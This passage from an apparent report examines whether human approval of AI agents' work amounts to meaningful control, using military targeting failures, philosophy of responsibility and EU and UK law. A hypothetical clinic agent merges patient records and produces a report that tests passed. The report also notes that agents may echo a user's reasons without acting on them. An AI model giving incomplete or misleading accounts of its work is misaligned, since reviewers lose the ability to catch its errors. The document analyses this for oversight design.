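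Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But designers had given them a misleading display, and the plant's management had ignored recurring trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

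The rules for a system can also push blame onto its human operator. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, even though the autopilot controls it for most of a typical flight. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, these standards left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. Similarly, an AI agent that stops and asks for approval may have done everything its design requires, so any mistake that gets through looks like the reviewer's.

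Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had not delivered the dose. Press reports blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the operators' only sign of a malfunction had been patients' pain. Merged records would probably come to light slowly too, which might protect the clinic manager, but the clinic has a record of exactly who approved the conversion. Elish's evidence consists of a few famous accidents and mostly American press coverage, so it shows how blame can be misplaced but not how often.

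In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off in self-driving mode. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and intervene. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this was too simple. Uber had chosen to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it to attract technology companies, so both seem to share some of the blame. Tracing should prevent both scapegoating someone who had no fair chance to avoid the harm and letting everyone off when the harm was avoidable.

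### Four responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI can undermine. This report adds the clinic examples in the table.

| Gap | What is missing | What it could look like at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame for wrongdoing | Everyone involved has a legitimate excuse for not foreseeing the merged records |
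| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The manager cannot tell a patient why a stranger's appointments are in their record |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A publicly run clinic cannot explain the error because only a private supplier understands the agent |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of a duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Nobody regards comparing the old and new records as their job |

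Active responsibility concerns future conduct, while the other three concern what people owe after something has happened. It can fail in two ways that roughly match the clauses of the tracing condition. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that preventing harm from its products is someone else's job. Soldiers may know that they must use a weapon lawfully but lack the technical training to do so or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

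A measure that closes one gap can leave the others open. If the clinic had insurance that paid harmed patients regardless of fault, the patients would be better off, but nobody would have a clearer duty to check the next conversion. Better explanations of how the agent works might also fail to help the person who has to prevent the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that some systems may be understandable only after the event, and only to a small group of experts.

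### Answering without fault

On a rival view, the split case leaves no gap in one important kind of responsibility, which Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability. They hold that people who deploy an agent must answer for harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they were not at fault and could not have foreseen it. They must answer for it because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

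The idea comes from one of them, Maximilian Kiener, who proposes in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. His main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. All drivers have an obligation to guard against collisions, so this driver must answer to the child's parents.

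Answering for something means giving one's reasons to people who have a right to ask for them. It differs from accepting blame or paying compensation. After an accident, a driver can explain that he took every precaution and that the accident was beyond his control. A brief explanation or an apology may be enough. Baum and colleagues distinguish a justification, which shows that the conduct was not faulty, from an excuse, which admits a fault but shows that blame would be unfair. A person who can offer neither is open to blame.

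The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. On Shoemaker's account, people answer for outcomes that reflect their judgment, and this driver has no bad decision to defend or revise. Shoemaker also argues that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that the driver had an opportunity earlier, when he could take precautions against collisions in general.

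Kiener's positive argument starts from the claim that it would be callous for the driver to call the death bad luck and walk away. The legal philosopher John Gardner held that when people fail to do what they have reason to do, the reason still applies and they must do the next best thing. Kiener argues that for the driver, this includes answering to the family. Kiener admits that the argument is not conclusive. A critic could agree that the driver owes the parents an explanation but say that he owes it out of respect for people he has harmed, and that this duty doesn't make him responsible for the death.

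If Kiener is right, harm from AI usually leaves many people responsible instead of none. In one of Kiener's examples, a car's software speeds up whenever the road looks clear but sometimes misreads a gap in fog. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. Together, the software and the tyres cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. The developer and the owner must each answer for the whole accident, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it. At the clinic, the merged records reached the staff both because the script merged them and because the manager approved it.

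Baum and colleagues think that deciding the order in which several people should answer is a manageable problem of governance. Elish's cases suggest it may be harder, since people tend to demand an answer from the nearest person first and may stop there. Patients can easily find the clinic manager, but not the engineers who built the agent.

Strict answerability is also not evidence of control. The lorry driver must answer for a death that he could not have prevented at the time. So a clinic director is wrong to argue that the manager must have been in control because the manager has to answer for the records. Meaningful human control is enough to make a person responsible, but on this view a person can also be responsible without it.

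### Whether a click can make someone responsible

An employer or developer might hope to make someone responsible for an agent's work by agreement, because that person clicked "approve" or accepted terms of use that require them to check the work. Some acts do change what people owe each other simply because someone performs them. For example, a patient permits an operation by consenting to it. The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a senior military commander could similarly accept, in advance, blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do.

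Unlike consent, blame does not seem to depend on what a person has agreed to. To blame someone is to find fault with them, and a declaration cannot create the fault. It is unfair to blame a commander who took every reasonable precaution, whatever they agreed to, while a careless commander deserves blame even without having agreed to anything. The same applies to a manager who clicks a button to approve an AI agent's work.

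People may be more able to take on a duty to answer. On Kiener's (2025) account, taking responsibility could be a power to take on such a duty. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* discusses "responsibilisation", a term it takes from the philosopher John Danaher, in which people openly accept responsibility for a difficult choice instead of passing it on. The paper extends the idea to people who must decide without knowledge they have no way of getting, such as a radiologist who defers to an AI system.

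The manager could do something similar by telling the director, "I can't check this conversion, but I have decided to go live, and I will explain that decision to any patient it harms." By contrast, clicking "approve" below a report that all tests passed usually expresses a belief that the conversion is correct. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) reports an argument by Pozzi and Santoni de Sio that users' formal participation is not enough if a system admits only the preferences it can recognise. The manager's screen has this problem if it offers only "approve" and "reject", because the manager then can't give the more honest answer, "I can't judge this".

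Terms of use have the same weakness. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may remind users that others could hold them to account, but it does not identify the mistakes to look for. A notice that the tests did not include patients with the same name and birth date would bring the manager much closer to meeting the first clause. Accepting the terms, with or without such a notice, would add no understanding. A contract may still settle the legal question of who pays for the damage.

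An approval log that records only a name and a time is also poor evidence of who was responsible, because it shows only that somebody clicked. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), records can support an assessment of liability only if they show who controlled a given part of the work, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened.

### Who answers for the merged records

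On the facts in the table, the clinic's conversion fails the tracing condition. The manager accepts responsibility for the records but is in much the same position as the overconfident commanders, having had no training or information that would reveal what the tests could miss. Small changes to the facts would lead to different people:

- If the developer had clearly warned the manager about patients with the same name and birth date, the manager would have met both clauses, and going live without a check would have been careless.
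- If the manager had asked for a receptionist's help and the director had refused in order to meet a deadline, responsibility would lead mainly to the director.
- If earlier customers had reported merged records and the developer had left this out of its instructions, the developer would have failed in its duty to make the customer's check possible.

In the original case, the manager cannot justify going live, because the records were wrong. The manager has a partial excuse, since few people without technical training would think of the exact fault. But the duty to check beforehand did not require guessing that fault. The manager could have asked how the clinic would notice if patients' records got mixed up, and a receptionist might then have suggested comparing the lists. The clinic has a weaker excuse, because it gave the final decision to someone who could not judge the work and arranged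 no help for them.

On Baum and colleagues' view, a patient who misses an appointment because of a merged record can demand that the manager explain why they went live, the clinic why it relied on that approval, and the developer why its agent treated two people as one. None of these answers would show that the manager had controlled the conversion. Even the manager who received the clear warning would have been responsible for a careless decision, but the approval would still have failed to respond to the merged records.

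Once a receptionist reports the first merged record, the manager knows what the agent has done and that patients may hold them to account. If the report comes within the thirty days, the manager can still undo the merge and so has no excuse for doing nothing.

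## What carries over from weapons and what does not

The clinic manager is most like an operator who approves or rejects the targets a weapon system proposes. A fully autonomous weapon has no such operator, because it picks its target and fires without anyone's approval. Armed forces have used systems that propose targets to an operator for decades, and some of these systems' failures are well documented.

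*What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic 2022) describes CODE, a US programme in which one person supervises a group of drones. The operator's job looks a good deal like working with an AI agent. The operator marks out an area to search, confirms the targets that the drones find, and then accepts or refuses the plan of attack. Marking out the area resembles plan approval, and the other two decisions resemble permission prompts. CODE has no equivalent of result review, because nobody can reject an attack after it has happened.

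More evidence comes from air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use to protect ships, bases and cities against aircraft and missiles. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 of these systems and examined several incidents in which they brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that as engineers automated more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapon to passively supervising it, a role that was minimal but impossibly complex. Studying disasters can show how approval breaks down, but not how often operators correctly overruled a machine.

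### Iran Air Flight 655

Besides the forgotten range setting and the misread flight schedule, there was a problem with track numbers aboard USS Vincennes in 1988. The ship's combat system, Aegis, labelled each aircraft with a track number. It automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, and then 4474 went to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. Bode and Watts think the new numbering helps explain why the crew told him that the airliner was descending when Aegis showed it climbing. An officer who could have checked the altitude did not. The airliner appeared on the radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51.

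A second American ship, USS Sides, had the same radar data, but its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The comparison is a little unfair because the Vincennes was in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats at the time. Still, it shows that a person with this data could respond to the fact that mattered.

Tracking failed aboard the Vincennes because the captain was wrong about what the aircraft was. The captain would presumably have held fire if they had known it was an airliner. The Pentagon's investigators reported that Aegis had performed as designed, since telling one type of aircraft from another was the crew's job. An assessor who examined only the machine would therefore have passed it. Tracing is harder to judge. A ship's captain knows that others will hold them to account for an attack. But no cruiser with Aegis had been in combat before, and several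 senior people in the control room were reportedly unfamiliar with its computers. If they had no fair chance to learn how the system could mislead them, some of the responsibility lies with the navy that sent them.

### The Patriot in Iraq

In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and on 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. Three crew members died. The Patriot engaged 11 targets in that campaign, so these two mistakes made up 18% of its engagements.

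The Patriot's software sorts the objects on its radar into categories, such as aircraft and various kinds of missile, and shows them to operators as symbols. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The army had based the criteria for that category on the many such missiles in use around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also did not answer the electronic signal used to identify aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the call.

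According to Bode and Watts, the US Army used the Patriot in an automatic mode that let it fire unless the operators stopped it. But the British inquiry into the Tornado describes a crew that had to decide whether to engage, so the case seems to lie between an approval and a veto.

Both conditions failed. The system responded to features of flight that a friendly jet could share with a missile, much as the image classifier responded to snow. The operators added little judgment of their own, because the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The army knew before the war that the classification was not fully reliable and that the identification signal often performed badly in exercises. It treated the classification problem as a software fault that was being fixed and did not explain it to the operators. The lieutenant was therefore like the overconfident commanders in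 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's split case, who answer for a weapon whose limits only other people know. If somebody senior knew about the weakness and still chose to send the Patriot to Iraq, tracing may lead to that person instead.

Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before such systems use lethal force, but it has never defined the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for the army, thinks a "warm body" at the console has been enough to satisfy the requirement. An office rule that a human must approve an agent's work could easily come to require no more than someone to click "approve".

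Bode and Watts conclude from these incidents that operators need to understand how the system reaches its decisions and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise a particular decision. Understanding the system's weaknesses is part of tracing, while the other two requirements help an approval to track the facts. All three requirements apply almost unchanged to the reviewer of an agent's work.

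### Target lists in Gaza

The Israeli military has used two tools to help its analysts look for targets in Gaza. Habsora suggests buildings and other objects, and Lavender combines information about people. The Belgian research group GRIP (2025) puts Habsora's output at up to 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year from human analysts.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, relying on unnamed sources, reported that officers had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source calls the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and says they usually spent about 20 seconds on each person, just enough to confirm that the target was male. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

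A made-up example shows how little such a check could achieve. Suppose the tool marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and nine of those ten are men. Confirming that each target is male removes one mistake and leaves nine among 99 approved targets, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%. A man wrongly marked as a militant would pass the check just as a real militant would. If Abraham's sources are right, the approval failed the tracking condition in the same way as the clinic manager's did. The tracing condition may still have been met, because anyone who knew the error rate and still waived closer checks would be much like the commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon.

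The military rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it is completely false that the tools select targets autonomously or that the army uses them to strike unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a database, not a list of people soldiers may attack. Under its rules, an analyst must independently examine each suggestion from Habsora, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander must then assess the expected harm to civilians from that particular strike before deciding whether to carry it out. An arrangement that worked like this could meet both conditions.

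The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military mostly describes its rules and Abraham's sources describe what officers did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests the tools could have been a useful start if analysts had examined each suggestion further. Whether they did is still in dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems, which nobody outside the military appears to have had.

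Some criticism would apply however long the reviewers took. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, even a patient reviewer would have needed evidence from elsewhere to catch the errors. A review by IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, lists another reported concern, the lack of assessments after strikes, which could have improved how the tools were used. Reviewers can't learn when to be suspicious if they never find out which targets were wrong.

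### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed 157 people, by a UN mission's count. American policy requires humans to select all targets, but planners were using Maven, an AI system that lets them do hours or days of work in seconds. Defense One (2026) concludes that the process ran faster than people could validate its steps. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) reports that the preliminary inquiry attributed the error to outdated target data.

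Tracking failed here because the building was still designated a target about ten years after its use had changed. Whether tracing failed is less certain. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* observed that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But in July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the targeting software contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Those warnings were undercutting defeaters. If both reports are right, responsibility lies more with whoever decided to ignore the warnings than with a reviewer who never saw them.

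By late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that AI's role remained unresolved, although Bloomberg had found that Maven recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but a human also made the final decision aboard the Vincennes. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI system misidentified the school is too narrow, and that the whole targeting arrangement needs examination. The two conditions also require examining the whole arrangement.

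### Fixed reasons and changing ones

In each of these cases, it is fairly clear what the correct result would have been. The laws of war protect civilians, so the captain of the Vincennes did not have to decide whether shooting down an airliner was acceptable. Soldiers still need judgment to apply the law, for instance to tell whether a civilian has joined the fighting, but they do not make up the law during the mission. An agent's user, by contrast, often starts with a rough idea of a correct result and revises it after seeing the work. The clinic manager might ask for one record per patient and realise only later that a child's record also needs a parent's phone number.

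This difference affects tracking. Checking an agent only against reasons fixed in advance, as an assessor might with a weapon, is too lenient, because the agent can keep following its original instruction after the user no longer wants the result. The tracking condition itself does not have this flaw, since it requires behaviour to change when the relevant reasons do. An assessor could test this by changing one requirement halfway through a trial job and checking whether the finished work reflects the change. However, it would be unfair to fail an agent for missing a wish its user had not yet formed.

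### Training, rank and a chain of command

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that whether someone is in control depends partly on their place in a recognised system of duties. A military operator has such a place, training for it, and superiors to consult. Under the Israeli military's rules, a target passes from an analyst to an intelligence officer and then to a commander. The clinic manager has to fill all three roles without training for any.

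The first clause of the tracing condition is therefore harder for users to meet. The test will be too lenient when applied to agents if an assessor presumes, as an army might, that whoever is assigned to approve also has the required knowledge. The Patriot shootings show that this presumption is risky even in an army. The lieutenant had rank and some training but had not learned about the relevant weakness.

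Requiring something like military certification for every user would be too strict, though. For a small job, a page listing known failures might be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose studying whether drivers of cars with assisted cruise control are in practice able and motivated to do their part, and using training and licensing to fill any gaps. Employers could do this kind of study on a small scale by giving a few reviewers a job with a known fault and watching what they check.

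### Mistakes that people can undo

A weapon has to respond to the relevant reasons before it fires, because no one can reverse a death. But users can undo much of an agent's work, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup or canceling a mistaken order, so a response that comes after the action may still protect the people concerned. For this kind of work, it would be too strict to require the whole response before approval. Weapons and agents therefore differ in how late a response can come and still count as tracking.

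Being able to undo a mistake helps only if somebody notices it in time and undoing it removes the harm. If an agent emails a patient's details to a stranger, no backup can reverse the disclosure. As with a weapon, people have to exercise control before that step, even when the rest of the job is harmless. An assessor should sort an agent's actions by whether people can undo them, rather than treat "office work" as a single category.

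### Machines deciding over life

The objection that a machine should never decide to kill has no counterpart when an agent moves appointments between databases. This difference doesn't change either condition, since both allow people to delegate decisions to machines, but it does change what follows when an approval fails them. In war, someone could want a human to decide out of respect for the person who may die, even if the human doesn't make the decision more accurate. Routine work gives no comparable reason to keep an approval that adds nothing, so an assessor who insisted on a human decision for its own sake would make the test too strict.

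Agents also do work that is not routine. If an agent decides who receives a benefit or which patient a doctor sees first, people may reasonably want a human to make that decision, for reasons similar to those of people who oppose autonomous weapons.

### Telling an agent what matters

The commander of a ship with Aegis controls it largely by choosing among what Davidovic calls "doctrines", which set how much the system does by itself against each kind of threat. The user of an AI agent can tell it in ordinary language that two patients may share a name and a birth date, and the agent can ask about anything an instruction leaves unclear. The user's reasons can therefore influence what the agent does without an approval. Testing only the approval would be too strict, because it could miss tracking in an arrangement where the agent had responded to its user's reasons from the start.

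People can also fairly expect more of an agent that can ask. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran said the operator had about ten seconds to react and had tried but failed to reach superiors for authorisation. An agent converting a clinic's records has time to reach someone and ask, so it does not have that excuse for guessing.

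An agent's question helps only if the user can answer it. The clinic manager would have learned as little from being asked to confirm the agent's matching key as from reading the script. But if the agent had asked whether two entries with the same name and birth date always belong to one person, any receptionist could have said no. Conversation can also make an assessor too lenient, because an agent can repeat a user's reason back without acting on it. To check whether the agent acts on the reason, the assessor can run the same job with and without the instruction and compare the results.

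### When the agent writes the account

Patriot operators also depended on a machine's account of what it had found, since the symbol on the screen came from the software that had misclassified the jet. But engineers choose such symbols in advance, and instructors can teach operators how each one may mislead. An agent writes a new account for every job, so reviewers are much harder to train this way. This weakens tracking, and also tracing if the reviewer knows the agent's limits only from what the agent reports. A test suited to fixed displays would therefore be too lenient for agents.

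Davidovic describes another way a display can undermine control. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and when the combination performs badly, they often keep changing how the screen presents the data until operators reliably accept the right answers. Davidovic imagines a targeting system whose testers wrongly distrust it whenever a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but is not one. Once the developers remove the misleading detail, the testers rightly agree with the machine more often. But their agreement is now weak evidence that they are in control, because the developers designed the screen to produce it. If a real school bus is ever beside the target, the operator may not see it.

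Companies that sell agents have a similar incentive, because customers dislike interruptions and a report that people readily accept looks like a good one. If approvals have become quicker and smoother since the last version, an assessor should check what the new approval screen leaves out.

### Long sequences and large numbers

Article 36 could ask for control over individual attacks because an attack is a recognisable event with its own victims and legal judgment. An agent may do harm without any comparable event. In the cases of the research leader's refused meetings and the invoice rows sent to an auditor, each step looked acceptable on its own. Testing each step separately is therefore too lenient about tracking, and the assessor has to ask whether the whole sequence would have changed if the user's reasons had been different.

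Weapons also have this problem to some extent. In American planning, staff turn a database of targets into a war plan and then into orders for particular units, so an outdated entry can pass through several stages without anyone having a new reason to question it. But that sequence ends in a strike, which everyone knows is dangerous, while an agent's may end with something as ordinary as attaching a file.

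Military reviewers can also face large numbers of requests. At 20 seconds each, a reviewer could approve 180 targets in an hour. The Patriot crews had the opposite problem. An internal army review blamed the shootings partly on a lack of vigilance among operators who had too little to do. A user of an agent can face both problems in one day, waiting for long stretches and then getting a burst of prompts, and usually has no second reviewer to share the work.

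The volume of approvals mainly affects tracking. A test of a single approval, with a fresh reviewer who knows which request matters, will be too lenient. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so the relevant catch rate is the one from the middle of a working day. Volume may also weaken the second clause of tracing, because someone who has approved 200 requests by lunchtime may not regard any of them as their own decision.

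### Whether a standard for lethal force suits office work

A sceptical employer could say that this test is out of proportion for office work. Armies need a demanding standard because they kill people, whereas a mistake in an office usually wastes time or money. Businesses could not function if every signature had to meet a test from the debate on autonomous weapons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended their account to apply beyond weapons, but their intention does not show that it does. Better evidence is that Fischer and Ravizza developed the theory behind its two conditions for people's everyday actions, so applying it to weapons was already an extension. The account also does not hold every system to military rules. A self-driving car may be under meaningful human control even if it cannot comply with the laws of war, because those laws are not among the relevant reasons on a road.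 How responsive a system must be to the relevant reasons also depends on the setting. The conditions therefore carry over to offices without the military's level of strictness.

The employer could object that an adjustable standard is not a real standard, because an organisation can lower it until its own approvals pass. This is a weakness, but an approval that would have been the same with or without a given fault does not meet the standard for that fault, however low the standard is set. An office setting also does not guarantee low stakes, since the Dutch tax officials worked in offices.

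The employer is right that control is not always worth the effort. Someone who lets an agent sort holiday photographs may not mind if nobody controls the order. An approval that fails the test does little harm in that case, as long as no one later cites it as proof that a human was in control.

### The thirty days at the clinic

Most of the differences count against the clinic. The manager had no training in what such agents get wrong and no superior who knew more. The agent could have asked about patients with the same name and birth date but did not, and it wrote the report the manager relied on. The number of requests made no difference, because the manager answered only one that mattered. In the clinic's favour, the old system stays available for thirty days.

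How much those days are worth depends on the chance that somebody notices a merged record before they run out. Suppose that each patient contacts the clinic twice a year on average, at random times, and that half of the contacts involving a merged record reveal the mistake. Each affected patient then exposes it at an average rate of once a year, and for N affected patients and a period of t years:

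**chance that someone notices = 1 − e^(−N × t)**

| Pairs of patients merged | Patients affected | Chance that someone notices within 30 days | Days needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 28% | 273 |
| 5 | 10 | 56% | 109 |
| 10 | 20 | 81% | 55 |

The thirty days protect patients reasonably well against a large mistake but poorly against a small one. If only two pairs of records were merged, the clinic will probably lose the old system before anyone notices the mistake. Even if every contact with a merged record revealed the mistake, the chance of discovering it in time would rise only to 48%. The first discovery matters most because a sensible clinic would then search for other cases.

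An assessor can give the clinic some credit for this under the tracking condition, but less where the old system cannot reverse the harm. The clinic can separate two merged records, but it cannot take back what a receptionist has read out to the wrong patient or restore a missed appointment.

The thirty days do not improve the approval itself, since the manager would have gone live with either version of the conversion. But they could have made going live more reasonable. If the manager had asked a receptionist to compare the sorted patient list with the new records in the first week, the clinic would almost certainly have found the merged pairs while it could still separate them. The manager would then have been approving a trial period that included a check, which someone who cannot read code can judge.

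## How legal and other tests judge a person's approval

People who approve a machine's output must sometimes meet a legal standard too. The EU's data protection law restricts automated decisions about people, and its AI Act will require human oversight of some AI systems from December 2027. Lawmakers wrote both laws mainly to protect the people a system affects, and neither defines control. An approval can therefore satisfy the law without giving anyone control, and meaningful human control does not guarantee that a system complies with the law.

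### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European regulators, treats this as a general prohibition in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

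The guidelines give the example of an online loan application. The decision is solely automated if an algorithm makes it and the applicant receives the answer automatically, but not if a human decides with the help of a profile that software produced. Because a lender can escape the prohibition by adding a person, it has a reason to add one who contributes nothing to the decision.

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the regulators' warning that organisations cannot avoid the rule "by fabricating human involvement". Routinely applying the machine's profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", and the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

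The requirement of actual influence resembles tracking, and competence overlaps with the understanding that tracing requires. But the guidance does not specify how much influence is required. The Dutch data protection authority observed in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody had yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful. The word "meaningful" has caused the same trouble in weapons policy.

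### Symbolic review at Uber

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had permanently closed several drivers' accounts. Uber argued that humans were in the loop because a risk team in Kraków reviewed such cases. The court rejected this argument, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that the evidence did not show the review to be more than "purely symbolic". The evidence included no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after an initial block and based its decision on the conversation.

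An approval log with names and times would have done little to help Uber, because the dispute was about what the reviewers contributed. Records of when they had disagreed with the software, and why, might have helped. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to reasons, and showing that it does takes similar evidence.

The court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, Ola's drivers had asked about their fraud probability scores, their earning profiles and how journeys were allocated. Across the Uber and Ola cases, the court classed several such processes as automated decisions, including the calculation of fraud scores.

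In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when choosing whether to grant a loan. So if reviewers nearly always follow an AI agent's recommendation, a court could find that the recommendation was the real decision and that the approval came too late to matter legally.

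### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new test, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Similarly, in Douer and Meyer's measure, the operator's share shrinks as the machine's classification accounts for more of the outcome. The Act sets no threshold for meaningful involvement, but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify.

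Unlike EU law, British law now generally allows organisations to make significant decisions without human involvement if they offer safeguards, though it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations in Britain therefore have less to gain from pretending that a human took part.

The safeguards include a right to have a human intervene and a right to contest the decision. Under guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, these cannot be token gestures either, though the guidance appears to predate the Act. The reviewer must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. Such a review could be more useful than a routine approval, because the person may supply evidence, never given to the software, that the decision is wrong.

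### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. A provider, meaning a company that supplies the system, cannot remove that status simply by requiring human involvement. Human oversight is one of the duties that high-risk systems must already meet.

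Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
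- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have a matching duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These provisions do not generally require anyone to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control.

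Understanding a system's limitations is close to the first clause of the tracing condition, but nothing on Article 14's list matches the second, which requires the same person to see that others may hold them to account. Article 14 also covers a narrower set of reasons than tracking does, because it aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It would probably not help the research leader whose agent kept turning students away, since her commitment to mentoring is a different kind of reason.

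The AI Act's provision on automation bias is weaker than it may look. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) points out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and that it divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it does not decide how many cases a reviewer handles in a day.

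### When the rules apply, and to which agents

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a few days before the deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

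The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but they weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure AI literacy among their staff and must now take measures to support it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026.

The Act covers AI agents like other AI systems, but its oversight requirements apply only to high-risk agents, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. An agent that selects job applicants would normally count as high-risk, unlike one that sorts holiday photographs.

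The draft guidelines, which are not binding, would extend the high-risk category in two ways that matter for agents. They would treat agents as one system when their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, as someone assessing tracking should also do. They would also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission says that "merely asserting" such an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough when the marketing promotes those uses.

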